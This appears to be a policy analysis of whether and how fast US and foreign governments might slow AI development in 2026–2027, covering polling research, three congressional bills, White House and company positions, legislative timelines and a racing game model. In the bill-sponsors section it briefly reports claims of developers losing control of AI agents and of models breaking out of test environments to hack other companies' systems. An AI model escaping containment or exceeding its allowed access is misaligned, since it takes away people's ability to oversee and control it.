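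AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like nuclear reactors or genetically modified crops. Its developers have a foreign rival and rich supporters, and opponents who can block the construction of a data center still can't control the research done in one. The main difference from nuclear weapons is that the leading AI companies have asked for limits themselves. Biologists did the same for recombinant DNA research in 1974, but they gave up some months of experiments, whereas an AI company would give up revenue it needs to pay for its computers.

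### Does policy follow opinion?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), studied 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had changed significantly. A year later, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. When opinion had shifted by 20 points or more and policy had changed, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion about 90% of the time.

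Polls on AI showed nothing close to a 20-point shift during 2026. Demand for regulation was already high and rose by a few points. The method measures changes in opinion, so it is of little use for studying a large majority that has wanted regulation for years.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did within four years. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect of their own. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time.

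Critics have mostly attacked the finding about income. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that middle-income and rich people agreed on about nine in ten of the same questions, and that the rich got their way only 53% of the time when the two groups disagreed. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the statistical method could easily miss real influence by middle-income people. Neither criticism removes the bias towards inaction, which matters more for AI because most people in both income groups want some regulation. If the 43% is used as a rough base rate, even a very popular AI measure has slightly less than an even chance of being adopted within four years. AI may well not be an average issue, but nobody can tell in advance whether AI measures will do better or worse than that.

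Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, suggests that public pressure is more likely to work once an issue becomes prominent. While few voters were watching, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and heard from few other people. Once more voters paid attention, politicians had more to fear from them and business lost much of its advantage. Something similar seems to have happened to the AI industry. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

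But the public can follow only part of an issue. Voters were watching data centers in 2026, but hardly any followed how a draft bill defined a dangerous model. Culpepper's argument implies that a popular AI law could pass amid public anger and then lose its force a year later, when officials and company lawyers decide how to measure the pace of progress.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress did a good deal of work on AI legislation in 2026 but passed none of it. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and relied on voluntary federal standards, but it would also have required large developers to write safety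 plans and report serious incidents. Seven weeks later the two introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and set national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately.

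The proposals became much stronger after the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
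| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |

Only the SAFE AI draft deals with recursive self-improvement. It would let the regulator make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on development inputs such as computing power. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft permits these limits but does not set any, so a regulator who opposed a slowdown could choose not to impose them.

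The sponsors mainly cite what AI systems have done as their reason for acting. According to a LawAI commentary, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the June draft. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointed to developers losing control of AI agents. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs spoke of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" and added that Americans were right to be worried. Visible progress therefore influenced officials in 2026 partly by persuading them directly. Public worry also gave them a reason to expect approval for acting.

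Strengthening the FRONTIER Act seems to have lost it Republican support. Obernolte sponsored the original bill but not the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. MONITOR has no Republican backer, and SAFE AI has one, Maloy, who stressed that the bill would leave Utah and other states free to set their own safeguards. That argument might appeal to more Republicans than a slowdown would.

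### The president, the companies and the states

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of the chief executives' September appeal. In his view, whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026) concluded in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that a major safety law or global agreement was unlikely before a major incident.

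Trump's administration has been more cautious about AI than his statements suggest. He signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the June draft appeared. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's requirement of approval before release as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Trump evidently accepts checks on particular models but opposes anything he thinks would make the United States lose its lead.

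By 2 December Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a more detailed plan than his September essay. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training or releases. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

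The 90-day wait could slow AI a lot or very little. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and each model helps to build the next. The wait would stretch that cycle to at most nine months, cutting the pace by up to a third. If AI had already shortened the cycle to three months, the same wait could double it and halve the pace. The effect would be smaller if engineers kept working with the previous model during the wait, as they presumably would.

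States have gone further than Congress in passing AI laws, but not in limiting the pace of development. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for the most advanced models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. These laws require a company to write down how it will handle danger and then follow that plan. They could make acceleration more visible to voters, but a company can comply with all of them and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

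### AI in other countries' parliaments

An American slowdown would be easier to defend if other governments wanted one too. The best evidence on what legislators abroad talk about comes from a study of AI and work, *Meeting the Coming Wave*. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to classify what speakers proposed.

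| Response to AI's effect on work | Share of proposals mentioned |
|---|---|
| Support and investment to speed adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for losses | 2.3% |

Attention to AI and work grew quickly, but even in 2026 fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with it. The restrictive category includes everything from giving workers a say over software to moratoriums, so demands to slow AI must be only part of the 21.8%. The radical left supported restriction most clearly. Radical-right parties mostly sided with the mainstream right, which favored adoption, although workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

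Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology, country and year. Parties may lose their doubts when they become responsible for economic growth, though the comparison doesn't follow the same party from opposition into office. Speeches about work also leave out most of what legislators say about dangerous models. Still, politicians in these parliaments mainly compete to show that their country will not be left behind.

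### A warning in February 2027

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 evaluators and several companies announce that AI now does most of the work of improving AI, and the public is alarmed. The new Congress will have been sitting for about a month. Bills still pending from 2026 will have lapsed in early January, but sponsors can reintroduce the same text in a day. Democrats will decide which bills get a vote.

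Getting enough votes is the harder problem. Even if all 54 Democratic senators supported a bill, it would need six Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 13 Republican senators and, even with all 259 House Democrats in favor, 31 House Republicans. Sponsors could attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually passes in December and which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed one in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

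Past emergencies suggest how long a law might take. Congress passed the Patriot Act, on surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on company accounts, took eight months from the bankruptcy of Enron, and the Dodd–Frank Act, on banks, took 22 months from the failure of Lehman Brothers. All three had a president willing to sign them. Once passed, the SAFE AI draft would delay most of its measures by another 18 months.

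| Route after a warning on 1 February 2027 | Law signed, emergency powers soon after | Most measures in force |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the Patriot Act | March 2027 | September 2028 |
| As fast as Sarbanes–Oxley | October 2027 | April 2029 |
| As slow as Dodd–Frank | December 2028 | June 2030 |
| New president in January 2029, then eight months | September 2029 | March 2031 |

By comparison, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members want an industry-wide pause.

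The estimated date depends on the method. Fitting the main model to METR's findings on Anthropic gives a middle estimate of February 2027, the month of the imagined warning. A simpler projection gives July or September 2027, and one based on AI company staff's own reports of how much more productive they have become gives mid-2028. If the true date is September 2027, only a law passed as fast as the Patriot Act would come first, and only its emergency powers would be in force by then. Most of the measures would still be a year away. If progress is twice as fast as before, an 18-month delay would allow as much progress as three years did at the earlier pace.

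Emergency powers also need somebody willing to use them. The SAFE AI draft would give them to the commerce secretary, whom Trump appoints, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Even the quickest route therefore depends on persuading an administration that opposes a slowdown. If it were persuaded, it might hardly need the new law, since it was already pressing companies to accept outside auditors in 2026.

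The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, more than 21 months after the imagined warning, but it would begin to matter much sooner because candidates will spend 2027 looking for issues. Every House seat is also up for election that day. In December the newsletter *Transformer* published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. In the same series, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trump can't run again, so pressure on him would have to come from Republicans who can still run for office.

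### If AI progresses more slowly

The forecast deserves some caution because these forecasters revise their estimates quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has expected the fastest progress among them, moved his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied for November. METR's report was the largest reason for the new dates, and it covers one company. Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own work a month earlier.

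Members of the same group earlier estimated a slower timetable. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable tasks was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario. In that scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which by similar arithmetic would mean roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

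A law signed in March 2027 would then have its main measures in force by September 2028, around the middle of the slower of these two periods. One signed in October 2027 would take full effect just before that period ended. A law delayed until a new president took office would come into force after the period ended, even if Congress dropped the 18-month delay. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator has to hire people who understand the models and then write the standards. Congress could save time by funding that work before it agrees on the limits.

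If the change came only in the 2030s, every route in the table could produce working rules beforehand. But Downs's cycle of attention implies that public interest would fade within a year or two of the warning, while the expected danger was not yet visible. Some members of Congress would point out that the alarm of 2027 had been premature. The extra time would help only if somebody kept up the public pressure, or if a law passed early and survived, as Austria's nuclear ban did.

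### When alarm speeds up a race

All of these dates depend on the assumption that alarm pushes governments towards restraint. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, alarm pushed the United States towards building the hydrogen bomb. A warning that AI is improving itself is also a sign to governments and investors that whoever leads may soon be much further ahead. Trump's remark about winning shows that a president can readily draw that conclusion.

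Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can still serve a state's own interests. Two of them are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A race carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, and the outcome depends largely on how bad the leaders think that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

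In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. The rivals are equal, so each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state that races alone is assumed to win 80% of the time (an invented figure). The 15% risk applies whenever a racing state wins. Each entry is a state's average payoff.

| Cost of catastrophe | If the rival pauses: pause or race | If the rival races: pause or race | Stable result |
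|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.56 | 0.08 or 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.28 or −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 or −0.52 | −1.00 or −1.08 | Both pause |

If leaders think a catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If they think it would be ten times as bad, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so they need no treaty. If they think it would be four times as bad, each would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race. In that case, frightening both governments is not enough, because they also have to be able to check on each other.

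A warning about self-improving AI changes how harmful leaders think a catastrophe would be, but it may also convince them that superintelligence is possible and that the winner would gain an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues find that both of these beliefs favour racing. In the simplified version, pausing becomes the better reply to a rival's pause once the harm passes 0.25 if the loser keeps half the value of a win, but only once it passes 1.5 if the loser gets nothing. A warning that stressed the loss of human control would therefore favour restraint, whereas one that stressed the power of whoever finishes first could encourage racing, and most real warnings contain both messages.

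Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, though they think it is growing. Much of their evidence is expert statements and public opinion, especially in America, but in their model leaders' beliefs are what matter. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), which would put him near the top row of the table. Public pressure could change his decision without changing that belief if racing would lose him votes, but that would require voters to fear AI more than they feared losing to China. The model also treats each state as a single player, but an American company that expects to beat its American competitors has its own reasons to race, whatever Washington and Beijing agree.

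Public alarm could also make AI development more secret. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Officials who believe that have good reason to make companies publish less. If a law applies only to released models, companies also have a reason to keep their strongest systems unreleased, because they could then use them for research without any check. The SAFE AI draft would close this gap by requiring tests before internal use as well. But if the government classified the results, as Truman's administration did with the case against the hydrogen bomb, voters would again learn about the decision only after officials had made it.
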